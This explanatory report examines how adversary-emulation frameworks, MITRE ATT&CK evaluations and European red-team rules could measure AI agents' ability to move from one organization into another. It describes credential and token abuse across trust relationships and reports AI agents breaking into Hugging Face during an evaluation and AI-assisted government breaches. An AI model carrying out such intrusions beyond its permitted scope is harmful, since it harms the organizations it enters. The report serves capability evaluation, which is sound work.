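# Adversary emulation as a measure of AI agents' ability to move between organizations

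## What movement between organizations is and what a test of it must show

Adversary emulation is an authorized exercise in which a security team reproduces the documented behavior of a known group of attackers to test an organization's defenses. The common vocabulary for this behavior is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and methods maintained by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organization. AI developers and governments now run related tests on AI agents, which are language models that work through long tasks using an agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.

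An intruder moves between organizations when it uses access gained at one to enter systems that another owns, administers and defends. Human groups have done this for many years. In July 2026, according to the independent evaluator METR, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Whether existing exercises and tests can show how good agents are at this depends on what the ability consists of, which is less obvious than it seems.

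### How one organization comes to accept another's identities

Computer systems admit people and programs that present a credential, which is anything the system accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a key or an access token. A company's own staff need access to its systems, and so do the outside firms that service its air conditioning, run its servers and process its customer records. A trust relationship is an arrangement in which one organization accepts identities or access that another vouches for.

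The simplest case is a supplier with remote access. The customer gives a contractor an account so that the contractor can maintain equipment without sending anyone to the site. MITRE's *Trusted Relationship* (2018) includes contractors for IT, heating and ventilation, elevators and physical security among its examples. The customer may intend the account to reach only the equipment the contractor maintains, but that equipment is often on the same network as the rest of the customer's systems.

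Managed service providers remotely run their clients' servers, storage and networks, so a small number of administrators at the provider have powerful accounts at many clients at once. PwC UK and BAE Systems wrote in *Operation Cloud Hopper* that providers generally have "unfettered and direct access to their clients' networks". In Microsoft's online office software, a customer can formally grant a partner or reseller "delegated" administrator rights, which the partner then uses from its own account.

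Shared login services work differently because they separate identity checks from the service a person wants to use. An employee logs in once with an identity provider, which verifies the password and any second factor, then issues a token, a piece of data that other services accept as evidence of a successful login. As MITRE explains in *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020), this spares the user from entering the same proofs repeatedly. However, a thief who obtains the token needs neither the password nor the second factor. Someone who can forge tokens can pose as any user of the service.

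Online services also issue access tokens to one another, so that they can connect without a person logging in. For example, when a sales department connects a chat tool to its customer database, an employee approves the connection once, and the chat company receives a token that lets its software read the database without learning the employee's password. OAuth is the usual standard for this. A stolen token bypasses the second factor and may keep working after the user changes the password, as MITRE notes in the entry on application access tokens in *Use Alternate Authentication Material*. Some connections also come with a refresh token, which its holder can use to obtain new access tokens without prompting the user. One connection can serve many customers. In August 2025, thieves used tokens from a single integration, Salesloft's Drift, to get into the Salesforce data of more than 700 organizations,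 as Konthalapally recounts in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue*.

All these arrangements are useful to an intruder because the receiving system checks whether a credential is valid but usually cannot tell whether the rightful holder is presenting it. Partial remedies exist, such as token binding, which MITRE recommends. It ties a token to a secret or a device so that a copy does not work elsewhere. But the customer has, by design, let another company make part of the decision about who gets in, so that company's security matters as much as the customer's own.

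### Machines, domains and owners

Lateral movement is when an intruder goes from one compromised system to others. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021), which presents a system for detecting it, explains that intruders have to move to other machines because the employee who opens a malicious attachment rarely has the company's secrets on their laptop. The paper considers lateral movement successful when the intruder both switches to a new set of credentials and eventually reaches a server that the original victim could not have used.

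Their definition covers only movement within one enterprise. All the logins they studied were between machines inside Dropbox's corporate network. An intruder can move between machines dozens of times in this way without leaving the first victim organization.

Large companies also divide their computers into administrative domains, each with its own accounts and administrators, often by region or acquired business. A domain trust lets users of one domain reach resources in another because the second domain accepts the first's login check, as MITRE describes in *Domain Trust Discovery*. When one company owns both domains, the same management can order changes in both, and one security team can read the logs of both if it has set up its monitoring properly. This distinguishes such a trust from one between two companies, though the two are technically very similar, which is probably why they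 get mixed up.

A boundary between independently owned organizations removes those advantages. The customer cannot search its supplier's machines, passwords or logs, or reset those passwords, except where a contract allows it or the supplier chooses to help. If the customer removes an intruder from its own systems, the intruder keeps any access it has to the supplier's. Legally, one owner's permission to run a test does not cover the other owner's systems.

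Crossing one of these boundaries does not always mean crossing the others. A program at one company can use a token to read a second company's records on a third company's cloud. This crosses an ownership boundary without breaking into a new machine in the ordinary sense. Another intruder may take over forty computers in five domains of one multinational and cross no ownership boundary. So the number of machines or domains an intruder reaches does not measure movement between organizations.

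### Where ATT&CK puts it

MITRE created ATT&CK in 2013 from an experiment in which researchers played attackers and defenders to improve the analysis of intrusions. Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri (2023) describe its layers in *MITRE ATT&CK*, a survey of research that uses it. A tactic is a short-term objective, such as getting into a system or stealing credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that objective, a sub-technique is a more specific version, and a procedure is a particular implementation observed in use. ATT&CK also records which known groups have used which techniques.

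The current release of ATT&CK is version 20, of October 13, 2026. Its Enterprise section, which covers ordinary company networks, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Al-Sada and colleagues counted 191 techniques and 385 sub-techniques in version 11. This growth lowers technique coverage, the share of listed techniques that a test includes or an agent performs, because the same test covers a smaller share of a longer list. The tactics also change. In its April 2026 release notes, MITRE announced that it had split Defense Evasion into two tactics, so older studies use a heading that no longer exists.

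MITRE describes an adversary using the Lateral Movement tactic as trying to "move through your environment", and in May 2026 it listed nine techniques under that tactic. Most involve logging in to or taking over more machines on a network the intruder has already entered. One technique, phishing from a compromised internal account, is by definition aimed at people "within the same organization".

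MITRE lists Trusted Relationship, the technique of entering through a trusted third party, only under Initial Access, the tactic in which the adversary is "trying to get into your network". It uses "your" in its definitions of both Initial Access and Lateral Movement because it writes for a single defender. To a customer's security team, someone who arrives through the supplier's account is entering for the first time. MITRE's detection advice follows the same order, starting with a login from a third-party account, then privileges unusual for that account, then lateral movement from the same session. For an intruder already at work inside the supplier, the login is a move from one organization to the next.

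Although this arrangement is sensible for defense, it is awkward for measuring what an attacker can do, because it puts a single ability under several headings. For example, an agent might steal an access token at a supplier and use it at a customer. The theft falls under MITRE's *Steal Application Access Token*, a way of acquiring credentials, while the token's use falls under Lateral Movement. If the token was issued as part of a relationship between the two firms, Trusted Relationship also applies, and it is the only one of the three labels that records a change of owner.

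A score built from these labels can therefore mislead in two ways. An agent can do well on every Lateral Movement technique in a test that takes place entirely within one company. A test can also record Trusted Relationship as used when it gave the agent a contractor's login at the start, so the agent never had to break into the contractor.

### Who reached whom in the menuPass campaign

A real campaign by menuPass, a group also known as APT10, Stone Panda or Red Apollo, shows the difference more clearly. American prosecutors charged two alleged members, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, in December 2018, and say the group's members acted in association with the Tianjin bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2018) covers several operations. The relevant one dates from at least 2014 and targeted managed service providers, mainly because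 of their clients.

According to the prosecutors, the group first broke into a provider's computers and stole administrators' credentials. It used those credentials to connect to other systems at the provider and in the clients' networks, including computers on which it had never installed malicious software. The victims were in at least 12 countries and included a global financial institution, three telecommunications or consumer electronics companies, a biotechnology company, a mining company and a drilling company. The group often moved data from one client to the provider, or to another client that may have had no dealings with the first, before sending it out.

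Reuters later named some of these firms. The Swedish telecoms equipment maker Ericsson dealt with five intrusions by suspected Chinese spies between 2014 and 2017. In September 2016, its security staff found that intruders they had repelled the year before were back, and this time they could see that the intruders had come in through a connection to Ericsson's IT supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (Reuters in The Star, *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers*, 2019). The hackers had penetrated Hewlett Packard Enterprise's cloud service and used it to attack customers for years (Reuters in the Taipei Times, 2019). IBM was another victim, and Reuters counted at least six more large technology firms, among them Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services and NTT Data (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Details of the Cloud Hopper Attacks*, 2019). The campaign affected five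 of the world's ten biggest technology service providers.

The Justice Department cautioned in *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* that every fact in the indictment should be treated as an allegation. But the indictment is not the only evidence for the route. PwC UK and BAE Systems, which had been helping victims since late 2016, described the same mechanism. The attackers used legitimate provider credentials for management systems that connected the provider to many of its customers, and stolen data flowed back out through the providers. The path from provider to client, which is what matters for measurement, is much better established than the attackers' identities.

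Both the prosecutors and the investigators wrote that the group moved "laterally" from providers to clients. MITRE's catalogue divides the same conduct up. Under MITRE's *menuPass* (2017), the access that clients had granted to providers counts as Trusted Relationship, the accounts that worked on both sides count as Valid Accounts, and the connections across a victim's network count as Remote Services, which is a Lateral Movement technique. Nothing is missing from the entry. But a reader who saw only the list of techniques, without the sentences beside them, could not reconstruct who was reached through whom. (MITRE has also published an emulation plan for the group, the *Menupass Adversary Emulation Plan*.)

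### What a score would have to reflect

Psychologists and educators who design tests have long had terms for the ways a score can be misleading. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. A mathematics exam in difficult English has weaker construct validity because some candidates lose marks for their English. Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the parts of the ability in roughly the right proportions. A driving test with no other traffic on the road has poor content validity, even if it marks everything else fairly. Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an outside measure of what matters, as when an insurer checks driving-test results against later accidents.

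Criterion validity is the hardest kind of validity to establish for a test of movement between organizations. The natural outside measure would be success in real intrusions that cross from one organization to another, but nobody can lawfully arrange these for a test, and victims often do not disclose them. The available evidence is indirect. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) mapped a year of investigations into real misuse of AI onto ATT&CK, and reported patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's breadth of techniques or technical sophistication shows how much risk that attacker poses. This counts against technique coverage as a measure of danger, though it does not supply a better one.

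For now, the case for or against a test has to rest mostly on its content and on what else could affect its scores. On those grounds, and given what happened in the menuPass campaign, a score for movement between organizations would have to reflect four things.

1. The boundary has to be one of ownership. Nobody really owns the companies in a simulation, so the requirement concerns what ownership changes in practice: separate accounts, separate administrators, and a trust relationship that links the two sides for some ordinary business reason. Two company names on two halves of one network with common administration do not amount to this. A test without such a boundary may still measure lateral movement well, but its scores are silent on whether the agent could have gone further.

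2. The agent has to find the access itself. It is fair to start an agent inside the supplier, since the ability in question begins there. But the agent should then have to discover a credential that the customer accepts, and work out that the customer accepts it. If the designers supply the credential or point to it, most of what remains is an ordinary login, and the score will be too high. The two marks from Ho and colleagues make a useful check here: did the agent switch to credentials it did not start with, and did it reach something its starting account could not?

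3. The two organizations need separate defenders. Hopper shows how much a single well-placed defender can do. The system caught 309 of 327 attacks in 15 months of Dropbox logins, with fewer than nine false alarms a day on average; 326 of the attacks were simulations, and a professional red team, people authorized to attack an organization in order to test its defenses, carried out the other. It did so by following paths of logins from machine to machine. When a path begins in another company's records, the customer's log holds only the last stretch of it, and that stretch may look like a contractor doing routine work. So the direction of the error depends on the design. A test with no defenders makes the agent look better than it is, while a test with one team watching both companies could make it look worse.

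4. The agent has to complete the whole chain in one run. Chain completion means success at every step needed to reach the final objective, and step-by-step scores can hide its absence. Take a chain of five steps and an agent that makes five attempts, failing at a different step each time, with the testers helping it past each failure so that it can try the rest. The agent has performed every technique at least once, so its technique coverage is 100%. Its average success per step is 80%. Its completion rate is zero. Even steady performance shrinks over a long chain: an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time, with failures independent of one another, finishes an eight-step chain in about 43% of runs (0.9 to the eighth power). Real failures are not independent, and agents can often try again, so the true figure could be well above or below that, and testers have to observe it directly.

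A completion score measures what the agent does alone, so it can understate how much the agent would help a skilled person. An agent that regularly gets through six of eight steps but never finishes has a completion rate of zero, yet it could still be very useful to a human intruder who can manage the other two. Estimating that help requires looking at where the runs stopped and what it would have taken to continue them.

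## What adversary emulation frameworks cover and score

Emulation plans copy what real intruders did, and MITRE runs public exercises built on such plans, the ATT&CK Evaluations. Both exist to help people defend networks, which limits what they can show about an attacker. The plans may still be a useful place to look for a test of movement between organizations, since one published plan covers menuPass, a group that went from IT providers into their clients.

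### From threat reports to a plan

An emulation plan begins with reports of real break-ins. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE's teams divide the work. Intelligence analysts choose a group and study published reports, malware samples and alerts until they can reconstruct how it operates and what it is after. Developers write the tools and build a mock company to attack. Detection engineers then examine the traces the attack leaves and decide what a defender should be able to notice.

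MITRE's *ATT&CK Evaluations Library Overview* sets out a standard structure for the finished plan. An intelligence summary describes the group's targets, methods and motives, citing public sources throughout. An operational flow gives the order of events from the first break-in to the group's objective. The procedures are provided in both human-readable and machine-readable versions. A team can run the whole scenario or individual tests.

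The order of events in an emulation plan has the least evidence behind it. MITRE acknowledged this when it published an early prototype based on a group called APT3. *Adversary Emulation Plans* says that many threat reports analyze malware or explain the first compromise, but few cover "how attackers are chaining techniques together". MITRE's staff filled the gaps from their general experience of red teaming.

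Every technique in a plan may come from a documented case while some of the links between them come from MITRE's staff. This probably does little harm when training defenders, who need to notice a stolen password whether the theft comes early or late. It matters more when measuring movement between organizations, because much of that ability lies in the links, such as which credential the intruder found and how the intruder learned what else would accept it.

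### The library and Caldera

The *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, is the main public collection of emulation plans. It has 11 full plans and 12 micro plans. A full plan follows one named group from its first entry to its objective. The groups include FIN6, which stole payment card data, and Sandworm, a destructive group attributed to Russian military intelligence. A micro plan covers a few techniques that tend to occur together, such as finding sensitive files and copying them out. The center says in *Adversary Emulation* that it added micro plans because full plans can be too expensive and complex for many organizations to run. None of the 12 micro plans focuses on trust between organizations.

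The center also lists questions that the plans should help users answer, all about the users' own defenses: how well they detect a particular group, whether they collect the right data, and how to build their staff's skills.

Caldera is MITRE's open-source software for automating this work. *Laccolith* (Orbinato, Feliciano and colleagues, 2023) describes how Caldera's central server plans the actions, while small programs on the target machines carry them out and send back the results. Caldera's users call these programs agents, but they are ordinary software that doesn't use language models. Some other tools are little more than scripts for single actions, which people have to combine into a campaign.

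Testers install Caldera's programs on the target machines in advance, so an exercise normally starts with the intruder already inside the network. The software also cannot hide itself, and Orbinato and colleagues write that testers therefore have to switch off antivirus products while it runs. The Pathfinder add-on shows which routes a known vulnerability would open to an intruder, but only within the network under test.

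Caldera's developers have long considered how many decisions Caldera should automate. Earlier research treated automated emulation as a planning problem, in which a program works out a sequence of actions for the adversary to follow. Miller, Alford and colleagues (2021) argue in *Automated Adversary Emulation* that it is a problem of planning and acting with unknowns. An intruder learns what a network contains only by acting in it, and has to revise the plan after each discovery. Working this way is much closer than following a fixed list to what a test of AI agents would need to measure.

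So far, though, MITRE's emulation work on AI has mostly treated AI as the target. In May 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) described planned Caldera plugins for emulating threats to AI systems. The initial scenarios included attacks that covertly give malicious instructions to an organization's chatbot.

### The menuPass plan starts after the crossing

MITRE's *menuPass Adversary Emulation* (2021) draws on 32 public sources and divides the group's reported activity into two scenarios. One covers operations against the clients, or subscribers, of managed service providers, and the other covers intrusions that generally began with targeted phishing emails.

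The subscriber scenario involves a boundary between two companies, the provider and the subscriber, but the exercise takes place on the subscriber's side. MITRE's list of what to test there includes discovery, credential theft, lateral movement and the removal of data, and omits initial access. According to MITRE's release post, as quoted by the security company SCYTHE, the scenario describes how menuPass reportedly got in but "ultimately leaves initial access to the interpretation" of whoever runs it.

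For a subscriber, initial access is when the intruder crosses over from the provider. The scenario leaves this step open, though it is the most important one to observe in a study of movement between organizations. A subscriber running the plan can hardly test the crossing itself, since it has no authority to attack its provider. The simplest solution is to give the testers an account like the provider's. The lateral movement that follows is realistic enough, but it all happens inside one company.

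### Two subsidiaries of one company

In 2024 MITRE emulated menuPass again, this time on a network it had built itself, so it could have simulated both a provider and a client without anyone's permission. MITRE Engenuity (2024), the subsidiary that ran the exercise, published results that June for 11 managed security providers, firms that companies hire to watch their networks. It described the scenario as a "multi-subsidiary compromise" that included "exploiting trusted relationships". The exercise also emulated an affiliate of ALPHV/BlackCat, a Russian-speaking ransomware operation.

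The menuPass targets were two subsidiaries of a single fictitious pharmaceutical company, as MITRE's *Scenario Diagrams* explains, so the boundary between them was administrative, although the description above could easily be read as movement between organizations. One subsidiary had six machines and the other had eight. Each had its own domain, and each domain accepted the other's logins (MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* gives the full layout).

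According to MITRE's *Scenario Overview*, the emulated intruder began with an administrator's stolen credentials and obtained others while moving from one subsidiary to the other. This formally meets the requirement that an intruder switch to credentials it did not start with, but MITRE's staff had arranged for the additional credentials to be there, and the people playing the intruder knew from the plan where to find them.

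The network also had a workstation outside both domains, which represented a contractor with trusted access. This was the closest thing to an ownership boundary in the 2024 design, but it was a single computer with no contractor's network behind it to break into. The menuPass scenario does not use it, at least in MITRE's overview, so it was probably there for the BlackCat scenario, which ran on the same network. Each participating provider defended both subsidiaries, so the subsidiaries did not have separate defenders.

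### Cloud systems and a test without results

The 2025 round, whose results MITRE (2025) published that December, was the first to include attacks in the cloud and the first to test whether products could detect reconnaissance, the attacker's early information-gathering. It emulated Scattered Spider, a criminal group known for tricking people and bypassing multi-factor authentication, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. Eleven vendors took part.

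The 2025 round had only one victim organization, with its own office systems and an environment in Amazon's cloud. MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* for that year shows two isolated copies of this setup, one for detection tests and one for protection tests. Amazon owns the cloud hardware, but the customer controls its own accounts and data there. An intruder who moves from the office systems into the cloud crosses a technical boundary, and possibly an administrative one if different staff run the two, but stays within the same customer. The 2025 round therefore came no closer than the previous one to testing movement between separately owned organizations, although its technology was more modern.

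The research firm Forrester's review, *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, lists seven protection tests, including one in which the adversary manipulated trust relationships with an identity provider. MITRE dropped that test because legitimate administrative activity was too difficult to tell apart from malicious activity, so it has no results. MITRE's list of the red team's machines includes an identity provider, so the trust was probably between the victim and the attackers' own server, which would not have involved moving between two victims either.

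It is unfortunate that this test was dropped, because customers face much the same problem when an intruder logs in through a supplier's account. If MITRE could not settle what a correct response was on a network it fully controlled, defenders in two separate companies will find it harder. A measure of movement between organizations would need some definition of a correct response before it could count an agent as detected or undetected.

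Forrester also reports that the round included unmanaged devices, which are computers that lack the company's security software, such as those outside contractors bring. These were a blind spot for many vendors. This is some evidence that entry through third parties is harder to detect, though the devices were attached to one company's network.

### What the evaluations score

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the first four rounds of the evaluation and explains how they were scored. Each round had between 109 and 174 attack steps and covered 46 to 53 techniques. In a detection test, the attack runs to the end without interference, and MITRE assigns the product's response at each step to a category. The lowest category is no data. The next is telemetry, which means the product recorded the event without judging it to be malicious.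 The top three categories are alerts: one that only marks the event as malicious, one that also gives the attacker's purpose, and one that gives both purpose and method. In a protection test, the product may intervene, and MITRE records the step at which it blocked the attack.

The results depend heavily on whether one counts steps, sub-steps or alarms. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the round on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps consisted of 174 sub-steps. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of the sub-steps entirely and recorded the other 152, but it raised no alarm for 88 of those it recorded. Its detection rate was therefore 100% by step, 87% by sub-step, and 37% when counting only sub-steps that raised an alarm.

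Sophos made such a claim in 2025, announcing that its product had detected every sub-step and earned the highest rating on 86 of 90. Forrester reports that Sophos also generated hundreds of alerts and was one of three vendors whose products blocked activity in a test where all the activity was harmless. After the 2024 round, the Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warned that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition (SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes the warning in full). Providers in the managed-services round usually cite slightly different figures. Field Effect (2026), one of the 11 providers, reports useful detections at 100% of attack steps in 2024 and a mean time to detect of 11 minutes.

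All of these numbers measure the defender. The attackers are people following a document, which MITRE's *menuPass Emulation Plans* calls "the primary document used to execute the red team scenario". They work with the vendors in a purple team, a joint exercise of attackers (red) and defenders (blue). MITRE also uses Caldera in the tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). The security firm NetSPI says MITRE runs the same procedures against every product in identical environments. This is the right way to compare products, because when the attack is constant, any difference in the results should come from the product or its settings, but it also means the results don't measure the attacker's ability.

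Participation in the program's main yearly round fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that MITRE may have made that round too hard. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called the evaluations "vendor theater" and complained that they focus too much on individual computers. MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026, and Field Effect has announced that it will take part in the 2026 evaluations. MITRE Engenuity has also invited providers to a third managed-services round, on cloud attacks.

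A British rival, SE Labs, began testing products for its PIVOT program in July 2026 and expects to publish results in January 2027. Its hackers follow complete attack chains, so buyers can see whether a product only detected an intruder or stopped them before they moved further. Poireault quotes the company's chief executive, Simon Edwards, citing attacks by autonomous AI agents, such as the one on Hugging Face, as one reason businesses need such tests. PIVOT comes closer to measuring chain completion than MITRE's step-by-step scores do. But like MITRE, it rates the products, and SE Labs' own staff play the attackers.

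### Putting an AI agent in the attacker's place

An evaluator cannot reliably score attackers by crediting them with whatever the defender missed, because the result depends on the defender's product and on what counts as detection. In the CrowdStrike round, 22 of 174 sub-steps went unrecorded, which gives the attackers a stealth score of 13%. If only alarms count as detection, they escaped in 110 sub-steps and score 63%. Both scores would be different against another vendor's product, even if the attackers behaved identically. This kind of score could compare two AI agents if both faced the same product with the same settings and counting rule, but it would still not show whether either agent could find its way from one company to another.

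A second possibility is to give the agent the emulation plan and see whether it can carry it out. Failure would be informative, since an agent that cannot follow a written procedure is unlikely to do well without one. Success would mean much less, because Caldera can already run versions of these plans without a language model. The plan also specifies which system to go to next and which credential will work there, and a test of this ability should leave those decisions to the agent. An agent that recovers when a step goes wrong has shown more than the ability to follow a plan, but MITRE's categories provide no way to record that.

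The evaluator could also keep MITRE's network and objective but withhold the plan. This would be a more interesting test, because the agent would have to find its own route. Step-based scoring would no longer fit, since the agent may skip many or all of the expected steps. The evaluator could still record whether the agent reached the objective, what help it had, and which defenses it got past. On the 2024 network, even a complete success would show movement only between two subsidiaries.

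Giving every step equal weight is also a problem. Shen and colleagues redrew several of MITRE's scenarios as graphs of cause and effect and found that some steps connect the other parts of an attack, while others can be removed without breaking those connections. A defender who misses a connecting step may be unable to link what came before it to what came after. Attackers also depend on some steps more than others. Suppose one of 90 sub-steps is the move from a supplier to its customer, and the testers help the agent past it. The agent could still score 89 out of 90, or 99%, without having moved between organizations by itself.

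The protection tests also don't put an upper limit on what AI attackers can do. A test is complete once the product blocks the scripted attack, but a capable intruder would look for another way in, and an AI agent can make many attempts at low cost. The evaluations therefore provide no evidence about whether a product that stops the script would also stop an agent that adapts.

### The case for the frameworks, and the objections

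The frameworks are still useful for testing AI agents. ATT&CK's vocabulary lets testers describe an agent's behavior in the same terms that incident investigators use for human groups, which makes the two easier to compare. NetSPI objects that the labels overstate what was tested, because a technique can have many procedures and the evaluations usually test one and treat it as representing the whole technique. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to an AI agent that has performed a technique once in one way. Testers should therefore report which procedure the agent used and where, and, for movement between organizations, who owned the systems on each side.

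The grounding in real cases is more valuable. An emulation plan has to follow documented intrusions, so it leaves less room than a puzzle does for a designer to invent obstacles that no intruder has met. The menuPass plan, with its 32 sources, is a good safeguard against tests that are hard in unrealistic ways.

However, that strength depends on what victims and investigators report, and movement between organizations is especially likely to go unreported because neither company has much reason to publish how the attacker got from one to the other. MITRE says practitioners can fill such gaps. It draws on its own staff's experience, and its page for the 2024 menuPass scenario acknowledges that Microsoft and CrowdStrike helped with the threat intelligence. Both companies also took part in that round as defenders, which could be a minor conflict of interest. Practitioners' input probably makes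 the scenarios more realistic, but it also means that a plan mixes documented behavior with expert judgment, and anyone who uses the plan to measure an agent should distinguish between them.

Repeatability is perhaps the frameworks' greatest advantage. MITRE publishes its plans and network configurations, so another team can rebuild an exercise and check the result. Results are comparable only within a round, however. Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that the evaluations are not a benchmark over time because each year's test differs so much from the last, and Shen and colleagues found that the scoring categories and metric definitions had changed between rounds. An evaluator could still track AI progress by running each new model on the same old round. But the plans are free online and may be in a model's training data, so a good result on the published menuPass scenario could reflect memorization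 as well as skill.

The strongest objection to using these plans unchanged is that they fix the order of events. Human intruders improvise, and how well an agent improvises is a large part of what an evaluator would want to know. Neither ATT&CK nor Caldera requires a script, however. Users can run parts of a plan separately, and Miller and colleagues wanted the software to respond to what it finds. The objection still applies to the ATT&CK Evaluations, which need a script because an attacker who improvised would give each vendor a different test.

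The last objection is that plans lag behind what attackers do. menuPass was breaking into service providers by 2014, but MITRE's plan dates from 2021 and the evaluation based on the group from 2024. MITRE updates the ATT&CK catalogue faster. According to ExtraHop, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to breach several Mexican government agencies from December 2025 to January 2026. MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK in October 2026, about nine months after it ended, along with new AI-enabled techniques. ATT&CK may still have a gap above the level of single techniques, since Anthropic found no entry for an AI agent that orchestrates a whole intrusion.

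A plan from 2021 can still be relevant to movement between organizations. Tools and malware date quickly, but the thieves who used Drift's tokens in 2025 exploited the same kind of trust as menuPass did. The menuPass plan would be more useful for testing this movement if it began inside the provider.

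## How red teams score an exercise and set its scope

A red team has more freedom than the people who carry out an emulation plan. It receives an objective, such as reaching a bank's payment system, and looks for its own way there over several weeks, usually without the knowledge of the bank's defenders, the blue team. This should make its results better evidence about an attacker, because finding the route is part of the work. However, a red team's purpose is still to improve detection and response, as Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues (2025) note in *From Promise to Peril*, a position paper on language models in security testing. (AI companies also use the term in another sense. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, applies it to experts who probe an AI model for weaknesses and dangerous abilities.)

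Companies rarely publish red team reports, but European financial authorities have published detailed rules on what the reports must contain. The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks and other important financial firms, and updated it in *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022) makes similar tests, called threat-led penetration tests, compulsory for some of these firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standards for these tests. DORA and its standards are legally binding and take precedence over TIBER-EU, as the ECB (2025) explains in its guidance for large banks, but the two differ little because the Commission modeled its standards on TIBER-EU.

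### What the reports contain

Before a European test begins, the firm sets "flags", key objectives in its critical systems, and the authority overseeing the test reviews them. The testers then work through at least three scenarios over at least 12 weeks. Afterwards they list the flags they reached and missed, the routes they tried, and the techniques that worked or failed. They also list any leg-ups, information or access that the firm gives testers who cannot get further on their own. The blue team, which learns of the test only when it is over, writes a second report comparing its own actions with the testers' timeline, and the test produces no pass or fail result.

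The number of flags reached is the closest thing to a score for the attacker, but it depends just as much on the target. A mediocre team may reach every flag at a badly defended bank. A flag also means less if the testers got a leg-up, such as being let into the bank's internal network. The ECB advises against ever giving testers direct access to a flag or switching off security controls to help them. A test of movement between organizations could similarly rule out giving the attacker the credential for entering the second organization.

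A flag can also be worth less if the defenders had already noticed the testers. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test and can limit the defenders' response to a detection so that the test continues. The European Commission allows "catch-and-release" as a last resort, in which the testers resume after the defenders catch them. Continuing makes sense in an exercise meant for learning, but a real intruder might have lost all access at that point.

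The time an attack takes is only a rough measure of the attacker's skill. After a European test, the authority issues a certificate that records the length of the active phase in days, but this mostly reflects the organizers' schedule. The testers' logs show how long each step took, but a slow team may lack skill or may be moving slowly to blend in with ordinary users. Comparing AI agents with people on speed alone would favor an agent that rushes, even if it set off every alarm.

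Detection and response times mainly describe the defenders, although a stealthier attacker will lengthen them. The European rules do not require average times, but a reader could calculate them from the timelines in the two reports. In its *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), the ECB also asks defenders to search their logs for steps they missed. The defenders overlooked a step if it was logged and nobody reacted, but if it wasn't logged, the attacker may have hidden it well or the firm may not have been collecting the right logs.

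The list of techniques shows what the attacker did, but little about how well they did it. Most of the expert judgment in a report is about the firm. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), testers rate how critical each weakness is, taking into account its place in the network and the further damage it could lead to.

The testers also judge how much skill the attack needed. In the ECB's example, they play a nation state but conclude that an intermediate hacker with existing tools would have been enough. This may be the most useful judgment in the report for anyone testing AI agents, because it indicates how difficult the target was. A break-in is stronger evidence of an agent's ability if the network would have stopped a beginner.

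### Ten steps at 90 percent

Technique coverage and chain completion can both hide where an agent fails. Suppose three AI agents each attempt a ten-step chain many times, and the sixth step takes the intruder from a supplier into its customer. Whenever an agent fails a step, the testers record the failure and give the agent a leg-up so that it can try the next step. The chain uses only eight techniques, because steps six and ten reuse techniques from earlier steps inside the supplier.

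Agent A succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and its failures are independent. Agent B always fails at step six, Agent C always fails at step ten, and neither fails at any other step.

| Agent | Average success per step | Technique coverage | Runs that cross without help | Chain completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 53% | 35% |
| B | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

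Agent A's completion rate is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, and its crossing rate is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. The first two measures do not distinguish the agents. Agent B gets full technique coverage because it performs the crossing technique inside the supplier, even though it never gets into the customer with it.

Chain completion separates A from B but gives B and C the same score of zero, although C enters the second organization every time. An evaluator measuring movement between organizations should therefore report unaided crossings separately. The Frontier Model Forum found that most of its member AI developers' safety frameworks include a danger threshold for largely or fully automated attacks. Chain completion is a natural measure for that threshold, but none of the thresholds the Forum lists mentions a second organization.

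The number of attempts can also greatly affect the completion rate. If agent A can retry each failed step once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its completion rate to about 90%, even though the agent is no more capable than before. Agent B still scores zero, however many retries it gets. Completion rates are therefore comparable only between agents that had the same time and the same number of attempts.

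### When failures are correlated

Agent A's 35% figure is correct only if its failures are independent, and real failures often aren't. An agent that misunderstands the network at step two may carry the mistake through the rest of the chain. If a defender locks the account the agent is using, several later steps may fail together.

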